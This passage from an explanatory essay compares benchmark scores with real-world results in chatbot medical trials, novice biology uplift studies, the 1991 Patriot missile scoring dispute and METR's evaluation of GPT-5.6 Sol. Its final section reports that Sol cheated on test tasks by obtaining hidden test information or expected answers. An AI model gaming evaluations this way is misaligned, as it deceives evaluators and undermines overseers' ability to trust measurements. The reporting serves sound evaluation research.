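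Users often got the diagnosis wrong even when the chatbot had got it right. According to an article for Gavi, chatbots "frequently mentioned the relevant diagnosis somewhere in the conversation", but participants did not always notice or remember it. The replies also tended to mix good suggestions with bad ones, and a user who could reliably tell them apart would have had little need for the chatbot.

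The published figures allow a rough stage table like the Sparrow's. Users failed to name the condition in about 65.5% of cases. If half of those failures came from an inadequate description, about 33% of all conversations failed at that stage, so the first factor is 67%. The second is the model's score on complete scenarios. The third is the value that makes the product of all three equal 34.5%, the share of cases in which users named the condition.

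| Stage | Rough factor |
|---|---|
| User gives an adequate description | .67 |
| Chatbot names the condition, given a full description | .95 |
| User picks it out and reports it (the remainder) | .54 |
| Overall | .345 |

On these numbers, perfect descriptions alone would raise the users' success rate to about 51%, and perfect recognition alone to about 64%, both well below 95%.

These factors are much less certain than the Navy's. According to the publisher's press release (Nature Asia, 2026), the researchers inspected 30 conversations by hand. If the estimate of "about half" comes from those 30, the true share could easily be from a third to two thirds. The description factor would then range from about .78 to .56, and the recognition factor from .47 to .65. The remainder also includes any case where the user described everything properly but the chatbot did worse in conversation than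 it had on the full scenario.

The stages also depend on each other. The same person writes the description and reads the reply, and someone who knows that a stiff neck matters is more likely to do both well. A chatbot can make up for a bad description by asking a question, so a later stage can correct a weakness in an earlier one.

There is a further difference from the missile. A Sparrow whose motor did not fire could not hit anything, but a person can name the right condition without any help from the chatbot, as many in the control group did. The better formula has two routes to success:

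U = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is how often the chatbot names the condition in conversation, a is how often the user then reports it, and b is how often the user reports it when the chatbot hasn't named it. If q is two thirds and b is 10%, a has to be about 47%, so users would be failing to report more than half of the correct answers they received. If q is 90% instead, a falls to about 37%, so a higher q implies that users were worse at recognising the correct answer.

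The phrase "user error" is also a little unfair to the users. In the headache case, the first participant reported a stiff neck, which is a warning sign, but the chatbot neither acted on it nor asked how quickly the pain had come on. Bean argues that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do. Lumley makes the same point by noting that statisticians, lawyers and plumbers also have to learn what to ask a layperson. As with the Sparrow's "aircrew" errors, some of the failures attributed to users had another source, in this case a chatbot that answered too soon.

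### Benchmarks and simulated patients

To check whether cheaper tests would have predicted this problem, the researchers compared the participants' results with those of standard tests without people. The publisher's summary says that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated interactions predicted it. In a simulated interaction, a second language model plays the patient. This method is tempting because it adds a conversation to the test at almost no cost.

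Later work suggests why simulated users fall short. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from a benchmark for AI agents, keeping the agent fixed. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They supplied more information at the start, pushed back less when things went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. A model playing a patient is thus least realistic at the start of the conversation, where about half of the mistakes in the Oxford trial began.

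Simulated users can also understate an agent's success. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that on the hardest tasks, agents succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants but never with simulated users. On a group of moderate tasks, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with people. A developer therefore could not correct simulated results by applying a fixed reduction.

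### Newer chatbots

The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024. OpenAI has since withdrawn the one it supplied, and a spokesperson told the New York Times that current models are significantly better on health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. If so, the first stage should have improved. Newer studies provide some evidence, but each differs from the trial in design, so none gives a figure directly comparable to the 34.5%.

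The experiment by Hua and colleagues comes closest to testing the weak point. On 28 July 2026 they tested three models, chosen to approximate the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on four cases that open with a vague message such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". The worrying facts emerge only later. For the sore leg, these are swelling in one leg, a long journey and hormonal contraception, which together suggest a blood clot.

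In 9 of 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A little early advice is often harmless, and some of those replies also asked questions. But a patient who reads "rest and ice" at the top of a long message may never reach the questions at the bottom. In one case, a person with diabetes who had skipped an insulin injection was vomiting, and none of the three models asked at the start about chronic illness or regular medication.

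Hua and colleagues then ran the cases again with a short general instruction to ask first, challenge unsafe plans and finish with a summary for a clinician. Early self-care advice fell from 9 of 12 cases to none, and the number of conversations with a usable summary rose from none to 10. The models could evidently do much of this already, but nobody had told them to. This part of the problem comes from how the company sets up the model, and is easy to fix. Even with the instruction, still only one of the three models asked about illness or medication at the start of the vomiting case.

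This is a demonstration rather than a measurement of how chatbots perform in general. Each combination ran only once, the cases were chosen to expose the problem, and no real patients took part. When the chest-pain case opened with the alarming words "chest hurt", all three models gave emergency warnings and asked questions without special instructions.

The level-of-care problem has persisted in at least one recent product. *CARE-Bench* (2026) describes a study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, in which the tool recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The advice in borderline cases was also much more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care, when a friend or relative in the scenario played down the symptoms.

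A Google study from October 2026 is more encouraging, but it measured something different. Researchers offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a medical appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports that people with either of two structured versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask than people with a minimally instructed chatbot. Clinicians also rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive. Participants reported how they felt immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether their appointments went better. It adds to the evidence that patients find a chatbot more useful when it follows a planned sequence of steps than when it has minimal instructions.

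### Trained users: Penda Health and its successor

A chatbot can help people much more when they already know the subject. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 medical students with a chatbot chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for 34 students without one. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a chatbot got the diagnosis right, and none of the students without one did. The students' training probably helped them judge which suggestions made sense, which many of the Oxford participants failed to do.

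At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult reads the electronic record as the clinician fills it in, so the clinician does not have to describe the case to a chatbot. The tool shows green if it finds nothing wrong, yellow for a moderate concern that the clinician may look at, and red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. It ran on GPT-4o, which was also used in the Oxford trial.

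*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, some with the AI Consult tool and some without it. The tool used the same model that members of the public could not brief properly. Independent physicians reviewed visit records for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer visit with such an error in every 18, and 13% fewer treatment errors. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors in history-taking (asking patients the right questions).

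Clinicians had to press a button to consult an earlier version of the tool, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. They also ignored a good deal of correct advice. Even a tool that is always right would affect only 30% of visits if clinicians consulted it in 60% and followed its advice in half of those. Penda therefore made the second version run automatically, adjusted the warnings so that clinicians would not learn to ignore them, and encouraged its use. The tool's effect grew after those efforts began.

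The result calls for some caution. Staff from Penda and OpenAI co-wrote the study, and both organizations had an interest in a good outcome. The reviewers judged the written record, and a tool that prompts clinicians to complete their notes can make care look better than it was. When the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

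A later randomised trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities took the patient's recovery as its main outcome. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly gave half of the clinicians help from a language model in the electronic record. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports treatment failure within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio (the odds of failure with the tool divided by the odds without it) was 0.77, favouring the tool, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The raw percentages, unlike the adjusted figure, favour the control group, which is another reason for caution.

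Both findings can be true because most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so a tool could prevent many errors and hardly change a failure rate of 2%. How much capability the tool delivers depends on whether the desired effect is a better decision or a healthier patient. Korom and colleagues give good evidence that the tool improves decisions, but nobody has yet shown that it makes patients healthier.

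### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, by contrast, governments and AI companies worry that a chatbot could give an untrained person the skills to make a dangerous virus. Much of the evidence for that worry comes from benchmarks, especially the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material.

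The test is hard, partly because of its scoring. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and no others. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with 4 statements and 0.1% of the time with 10. Expert virologists scored 22.2% with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any resources except language models or colleagues. When the test came out in 2025, the leading model outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities.

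In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran an eight-week trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to test whether such scores translate into laboratory work. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had 153 participants with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Each could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only instruction was safety training and a four-hour course on using chatbots.

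The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without any AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They had chosen these models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. The safety filters that normally block some questions were off. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

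Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about two and a half times as high.

The interval is that wide because few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

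Other results suggest that the chatbots helped a little. The chatbot group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, 21 of the steps were each reached by a larger share of the chatbot group. In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, a chatbot multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis was done after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, but it uses far more of the data.

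The gap between test and use can't be calculated by subtraction here, because the test result is a count of correct answers and the trial result is a count of people who finished a piece of work. Hong and colleagues could, however, observe where the chatbots stopped helping. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, presumably because much of laboratory work is easier to copy from a demonstration than to learn from text. In one task the models often gave wrong answers, which novices could seldom recognize, so the chatbot group asked for materials sooner but got the right ones no faster. Over the eight weeks, the chatbot group's belief that the models were helping declined, while people without chatbots became more convinced that they were missing out.

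Some of the skill participants lacked may have been in using chatbots. Four in ten of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture. But how much participants used the chatbots did not predict who succeeded at growing cells, so more prompting of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

Developers still use the Virology Capabilities Test, though sometimes only part of it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, leaves out the 172 of the test's 279 questions that require images, and warns against reading the result as a score on the whole test. The omitted questions are arguably the ones most like the problems a novice faces in the laboratory. The report also states that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

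### Novices with the same models at a computer

The strongest evidence that novices can get a lot out of a chatbot comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers. Novices worked through eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some problems. The models were of the same generation as those Active Site used, and several were identical.

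Here the chatbots helped a great deal. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with chatbots, above the experts' 22.2%. Across all the problems, accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. The odds ratio was 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of success rates.

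That is still well above the 1.42 from the laboratory, and above the upper end of its interval. The contrast suggests that the models contained the knowledge, that novices could extract much of it, and that answering questions was not what limited them in the laboratory. This evidence is only suggestive because the participants and tasks differed. The results on the written problems also came from just ten people, who each answered many questions.

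Here too, users often limited the results. Models working alone scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test where novices with chatbots scored 25.3%, and 60.5% on another benchmark where the novices scored 42.2%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Deferring helps only when the model is right more often than the user, and the trial at Active Site included a task where the model was often wrong.

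On one benchmark, the general-knowledge test Humanity's Last Exam, novices with chatbots scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This would put U above M, with people adding something of their own, but part of the advantage may have come from web searches, because a few participants found questions from the test posted in full online.

In another task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper at the start. The chatbot group scored 53.4% and the internet group 58.2%, which is no real difference. A chatbot seems to help most when the difficulty is finding the right information.

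### Why the laboratory result is reassuring, and for whom

A low U is a failure when people want a tool to work, but a margin of safety when the fear is that they will misuse it. The 94% score against virologists looks less alarming given that four of the 77 people who had the models completed the core tasks during a summer in a well-equipped laboratory. Hong and colleagues think the average effect on a task is probably modest, and their evidence supports that for these novices and these models.

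A trial of novices provides little evidence about anyone else. A skilled user can spot a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out the reply, and so would do much better at the stages where novices failed. Suppose a chatbot raises the chance of arriving at a sound plan from 50% to 90%. For a novice who can carry out a sound plan one time in ten, the chance of success rises from 5% to 9%. For somebody with laboratory training who can carry it out nine times in ten, it rises from 45% to 81%. The ratio is the same, but the gain is 36 points instead of 4. A trained person would often have had a sound plan already, which reduces the benefit by an amount that no trial of novices can measure.

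Active Site made success easier than in a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks and never requiring participants to join the steps into one project. But it also barred them from asking anyone for help or studying outside the sessions, which a determined group would do. Such a group would also not be a random sample of students, and only its best member would need to succeed.

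Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and they expect better tools and more practised users to change the result. The trial estimates U for one group in one summer. To judge what a capable adversary could do, a safety team needs C, the capability ceiling, which the trial was not designed to find.

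## The Patriot missile in 1991 and the problem of scoring real operations

In the two chatbot trials, the researchers could count successes directly because they had set the tasks and could check the answers or the laboratory samples. In a war, people have to estimate delivered capability from whatever evidence is left, and their estimates can be badly wrong. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army fired Patriot missiles at ballistic missiles that Iraq had launched at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The Army put Patriot's success rate at 96% in March 1991, 69% that May and 59% in April 1992. The fighting had ended before the first estimate, so only the scoring of the firings had changed.

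### An anti-aircraft weapon and an unexpected target

The Army first deployed Patriot in the 1980s as an anti-aircraft weapon. Software changes completed in 1988 allowed a battery to defend itself against short-range ballistic missiles. A second upgrade, PAC-2, added a faster fuze and heavier fragments so that Patriot could destroy an incoming warhead. The Army had only three PAC-2 missiles when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony from Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Emergency production put about 600 PAC-2 missiles in the region by the end of January 1991.

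The interceptor flies almost head-on at its target, senses it with a small radar and detonates, throwing out 50-gram pellets. It has to detonate slightly in front of the target, because the two missiles close on each other faster than the pellets fly. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) put the pellets' lethal range at 5 to 10 metres in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*. Expectations were high. Hildreth (1992) reports in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a review for the Congressional Research Service, that the Army described its engineering tests of PAC-2 against missile targets as completely successful.

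Iraq's Al-Hussein missile, which most accounts call a Scud, was a Soviet Scud B with longer fuel tanks and a much lighter warhead. These changes doubled its range to about 600 kilometres. It flew at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, while the Soviet missile that Patriot's designers had planned for flew at 5,200 to 5,900. The Army and its contractor adapted the software to the higher speed in less than a week.

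Patriot's designers had not anticipated that the Al-Hussein missile would usually break up as it re-entered the atmosphere. The warhead then fell ahead of a stream of debris, sometimes in a spiral, and the radar had many objects to follow instead of one. Colonel David Heebner, who commanded the American Patriot units in Israel, told Congress that the designers had prepared for an opponent who "pitched a fast ball" and met one who "threw a knuckle ball", a baseball pitch that wobbles unpredictably. Lewis and Postol (1993) quote this testimony in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* and break down the 158 Patriots fired in the war. About 47 went after debris and about 24 after nothing, together 45% of the total.

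Like the Sparrow, the Patriot met a target unlike the one it was designed for, but it failed at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, because the Army ran the system for longer than anyone had planned. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an error in the computer's tracking calculation grew the longer a battery stayed on. On 25 February 1991, after running for more than 100 hours, the Dhahran battery looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong place and did not fire. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. Two weeks earlier, Israeli data had shown some loss of accuracy after only eight hours. The Army had corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran the day after the attack. A short test would probably have missed this fault, even with a realistic target.

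### How 96% became 59%

The first figure was a simple count. An Army official told Congress in March 1991 that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds at which it had fired. For the later figures the Army gave separate rates for the two countries, and Sullivan and colleagues combined them, using about 28 engagements in Saudi Arabia and 16 in Israel:

- May 1991: (0.80 × 28 + 0.50 × 16) ÷ 44 = 69%
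- April 1992: (0.70 × 28 + 0.40 × 16) ÷ 44 = 59%

The Army calculated the 59% from 44 Scuds, although about 80 came down in or near the two countries. It left out those that landed before Patriot arrived, those that no battery could reach and those heading for places where they threatened nothing. These exclusions are reasonable for judging the weapon, but they make 59% a poor guide to the share of Iraq's missiles that Patriot stopped. The Army counted the Dhahran Scud as a failure, although no battery fired at it and an engagement normally required at least one shot.

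An engagement could also involve several interceptors, since batteries typically fired two at each target. The Army counted 26 successes from 158 missiles, or 16% per missile. That rate is comparable to the Sparrow's 13%, which was also measured per attempt. The deputy manager of the Patriot project considered the number of missiles irrelevant to effectiveness. Davis reasonably disagreed, because a battery that needs a dozen interceptors for each Scud will soon run out.

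The numerator depended on what counted as a kill. The Army recorded a "warhead kill" if Patriot had destroyed the warhead or turned it into a dud, and a "mission kill" if, for example, Patriot had pushed the Scud off course so that it did no significant damage in the defended area. The same firings give very different success rates depending on which of these kills are counted, much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has three scores from one evaluation.

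| What counts as a success | Engagements (approximate) | Share of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead kill or mission kill, on any evidence | 26 | 59% |
| Warhead kill, on any evidence | 22 or 23 | 52% |
| Warhead kill in which the Army had high confidence | 11 | 25% |
| Warhead kill with the strongest evidence | 4 | 9% |

### Missing damage as proof of a kill

The Army had little direct evidence of what its missiles had done. It did not routinely use data recorders at Patriot control stations, apparently because of concern that the recorders might cause malfunctions. Crews had to press a button to print what the radar was tracking at that moment, and few people would remember to do that under attack. Hildreth found such printouts for only about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills.

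The system's own reports were misleading. A battery's computer recorded a "probable kill" when an interceptor detonated about where the computer had predicted the target would be. Patriot's chief engineer said that the fuze could go off at up to six times the required distance, where the pellets had almost no chance of destroying anything, and that the system would still record a kill. The Israeli defence analyst Reuven Pedatzur testified that on the first day Patriots operated in Israel, the batteries reported hits on missiles that flew on and exploded on the ground. The House Committee on Government Operations summarised the hearings in *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*.

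The Army therefore relied heavily on evidence from the ground. If nobody reported damage from an engaged Scud, it took this as proof that Patriot had destroyed the warhead. Hildreth calls this assumption "negative proof" and considers it not unreasonable in a dense city, where people would notice a quarter of a tonne of explosive going off. But about a fifth of the warheads the Army counted as destroyed may have fallen in open or thinly populated country.

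The search for damage in Saudi Arabia was also limited. The main report covered about a third of the engagements there and relied on the work of one engineer, who spent 24 days in the country. He reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. Davis found that a photograph said to show a disabled warhead showed a fuel tank. A second source, a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls, included cases in which crews claimed more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The officer responsible for the spreadsheet said he had never meant it as an analysis of performance, and the Army dropped it from the April 1992 assessment.

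The negative-proof rule also had no baseline for how often Scuds would have done no damage anyway. Lewis and Postol note that fewer than one Scud in four reportedly caused casualties or significant damage, mainly because the missiles were so inaccurate. If the same share applied to the engaged Scuds and the Army had used no other evidence, a Patriot that never hit anything would have scored more than 75%. This figure is rough, because any real interceptions would have lowered the share of damaging Scuds. Some warheads were also duds to begin with. One landed intact in a Tel Aviv jewellery shop before Patriot was operational in Israel. If a battery had fired at it, the Army might well have scored it as a kill.

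Hildreth reports that the Army's assessment of Patriot's performance in the war rested partly on an assumption, drawn from prewar tests, that Patriot could be expected to destroy Scuds. The Army was therefore using expected capability as part of its evidence for delivered capability, and an estimate made this way tends to hide the gap between them.

### "9% proven" and "9% successful"

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992), a later report than the testimony of the same name, examined the engagements in which the Army had most confidence. It found strong evidence of a kill in about 9% of engagements, or roughly four. That evidence included holes or fragments from a Patriot in a recovered Scud, and radar data showing that a Scud had slowed dramatically amid debris. For another 16%, or about seven, the evidence was weaker, such as computer data showing an interception together with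 a report of no damage.

Many people have since quoted 9% as Patriot's success rate. The House committee came close to this when it wrote that a strong case existed for hits on "only 9 percent" of the warheads. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), in *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance"*, object that GAO never set a success rate of its own and never said that the Army's figures were wrong. They are right about this. If s engagements are proven successes, f are proven failures and n is the total, the evidence only puts the true rate within limits:

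s ÷ n ≤ success rate ≤ (n − f) ÷ n

With four proven successes, the lower limit is 9%. Stein and colleagues, two of whom worked for Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, accept eight failures in which a Scud caused extensive damage, which puts the upper limit at 36 out of 44, or 82%. The Army scored about 16 engagements as failures and two more as unknown. Counting only the failures lowers the upper limit to about 28 out of 44, or 64%. Both 9% and the Army's 59% are within these limits, so GAO's finding shows that the Army's figure lacks support but doesn't show that it is wrong.

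The lower limit is also somewhat uncertain. The House committee doubted even the best cases. Hildreth, who reviewed an earlier version of the Army's assessment, found only one claimed kill with credible data for every step of the engagement.

Israeli assessments put the success rate much lower than the Army did. The Army's claim of 40% for Israel implies about six successes in 16 engagements. Pedatzur testified that Israeli officers credited Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps partially damaging two others. Moshe Arens, the wartime defence minister, and Dan Shomron, the chief of staff, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The Israelis investigated each impact quickly and had set up test-range cameras near Tel Aviv, so their evidence was probably better than the Army's. They also used a stricter rule, counting any explosion on the ground as a failure,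 even if Patriot had destroyed the warhead and only a fuel tank exploded. This may account for some of the difference.

### The dispute over the television footage

George Lewis and Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for evidence in television news footage, which showed many of the engagements. In their 1993 paper, they analysed 33 intercept attempts in 18 engagements and found no unambiguous evidence that Patriot had destroyed a single warhead.

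A news camera took 30 frames a second, and a Scud moved about 70 metres between frames. Lewis and Postol used this distance as their unit of measurement. In the first frame to show a Patriot's fireball, they measured how far the Scud appeared to be from the fireball's centre, and they called three or more units a clear miss. The Patriot could have detonated at any moment since the previous frame, so the true distance might be one unit less, but two units are still 140 metres, far beyond the 5 to 10 metres at which the pellets are lethal. In one attempt over Riyadh on 26 January, the Scud appeared to be nine units away, which suggests a miss of about 630 metres. When the fireball covered the Scud, they followed the falling object towards the ground and took a flash there to be the warhead exploding.

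GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reported that experts from universities, industry and the Army considered the footage unreliable. They said that 30 frames a second was too slow (test ranges used 120 to 250), that one camera could not show depth, and that broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together. GAO itself did no technical review of the videos.

Sullivan and colleagues, a panel of physicists appointed by the American Physical Society, examined the method and found most of the objections unconvincing. They reasoned that a slow camera cannot distinguish a miss of 5 metres from one of 50, but can show a miss of several hundred. They also checked whether the bright object in the footage could be the warhead. From a height of 11 kilometres, a warhead should reach the ground in about 10 seconds and an empty fuel tank in 25 to 50, and the objects in the footage fell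 at the speed of a warhead. But the panel did not analyse the tapes itself, and one member, O'Dean Judd, had reservations about the identification of the warhead.

By then Lewis and Postol had extended their analysis to 29 engagements, scoring 28 as failures and one as uncertain. The Army counted only 18 failures among all 44 engagements. The two counts cannot both be right, even if every engagement missing from the footage was a success.

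In reply, Stein and colleagues sorted the 29 cases by the best evidence for failure in each. They counted eight with extensive damage and four clear misses without it. In twelve, the main evidence was a flash on the ground, which they thought a falling missile could produce without its warhead exploding. They considered the evidence in the remaining five weaker still. Two of the twelve flash cases were also clear misses by the panel's account, so they count as failures regardless of the flashes. Without the other ten flash cases and the five weaker ones, Lewis and Postol would have 14 well-supported failures, which would not contradict the Army's 18.

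The panel's energy estimates support Lewis and Postol on this point. A detached warhead hitting the ground releases about 74 million joules of kinetic energy, compared with 1,100 million joules from its explosive. Only a nearly complete missile would release more kinetic energy than the explosive does, about 2,700 million joules, and the panel knew of no footage of an intact Scud reaching the ground. Exploding warheads are therefore the more likely cause of most of the flashes, but the estimates do not establish the cause of each one.

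Stein and colleagues also described a hypothetical interception that would succeed but look like a clear miss. The camera films at an angle of 7 degrees to the Scud's path, so a jump of 33 metres appears as 4 metres, and a sideways separation of about 15 metres looks like almost four jumps. According to Lewis and Postol, only one of their 32 attempts came close to being filmed from such an angle, so the camera angle can explain few of the misses. Stein and colleagues have a stronger argument in two of the four cases they classed as clear misses, because they report that searchers recovered Scud debris with Patriot fragment holes or parts of a Patriot in it.

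One recovered dud shows how a doubtful case could be decided in advance under either scoring rule. A fireball had covered the Scud, the Scud's appearance had changed, and no flash followed. The Army credited Patriot with disabling the warhead. Lewis and Postol scored a failure. They argued that fragments were unlikely to have reached the fuze without setting off the explosive in front of it, and that an Israeli source had described the fuze as defective rather than damaged. Stein and colleagues replied that fragments could have come in at other angles and that some vulnerable parts were in front of the explosive. They also objected that under the MIT rules, Patriot could hardly succeed without making a Scud disintegrate. This is a fair criticism of a score of zero. The footage is much better evidence that 59% was too high than that Patriot destroyed no warheads.

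### What remains unknown

Lewis and Postol (2000) defended the panel's conclusions in another article, also titled *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, but the two sides were still working from different evidence. When the panel published its article in 1999, the Army's score for each Scud was classified, and Israel had not officially released its studies. So nobody outside government could match the Army's 26 successes to particular engagements and compare them with the footage.

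In 1994, the American Physical Society offered to study the footage together with the classified data. The Department of Defense declined, saying that another review would add little to what it knew. Such a study could probably have settled many individual cases, but not all, because most engagements never had a continuous radar record.

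## GPT-5.6 Sol and three scores for one model

AI evaluators have the kind of record that the Army lacked in 1991. When a model works on a test task, the testers' software logs the commands it runs, so a reviewer can go through the whole attempt. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had such logs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but still reported three scores for it: about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

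### How METR computes a time horizon

The scores are in hours because METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It doesn't measure how long the model runs, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

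METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, a mean that a single very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. When METR has no reliable timings, it estimates the length.

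The model then attempts the same tasks in a harness that METR has chosen and adjusted on a separate, smaller set. It gets six independent attempts at each task, within a limit on tokens and time, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as:

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. For an 80% chance, (t ÷ h)ᵏ must equal one quarter, so t must be well below h.

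How much shorter depends on k. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Their ratio of about 5.5 gives a k of about 0.81. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks, but it would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about 30 seconds. If the same slope held for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the highest that METR reported in November 2026, its 80% horizon would be about five hours.

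The 80% figure is less reliable than the 50% figure. METR (2026) pointed out in January that a two-parameter curve cannot fit its top and bottom separately. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at any task. The statistical critique *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

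"Half the time" is also an average across tasks with very different success rates. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed in every attempt at another third. Its results varied only on the rest, so trying again helps only with those.

### The evaluation of 26 June 2026

METR tested Sol on a suite of 228 tasks. It had doubled the number of long tasks in January (METR, 2026), but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By May, METR was warning that the suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

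With Sol there was a second problem. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies that the task forbids. In some attempts Sol obtained information about the hidden tests that would grade its work, or found the expected answer, instead of solving the task. The horizon depends enormously on what happens to these attempts in the scoring:

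| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | What does the model do within the rules? |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | What might it do if it tried honestly? |
| Successes | more than 270 hours | none given | What result can it produce by any means? |

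METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

A hypothetical task shows how the three scores can differ. Suppose that in six attempts the model solves the task honestly once, fails honestly twice and cheats three times. Its success rate is 1 in 6 (17%) if cheating counts as failure, 1 in 3 (33%) if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 4 in 6 (67%) if cheating counts as success. If it cheats in all six, the first rule gives 0%, the third gives 100%, and the second leaves no attempts to score. This happened with several of the long tasks in Sol's evaluation, which provide the most evidence about a long horizon. The upper end of the 71-hour estimate, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work and mostly reflects how little data remained.

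### What each rule assumes

Counting cheating as failure suits people who want working software, since they can't use a program that passes only because the model knew the tests. It is a harsh measure of ability, though, because a model that cheats on a task it could have solved gets the same zero as a model that could not solve it.

Discarding the attempts avoids this, but it assumes that they would otherwise have succeeded as often as honest attempts at similar tasks. A model may well cheat more often when it is not making progress. In that case, discarding them mostly removes attempts that would have failed, and 71 hours is too high.

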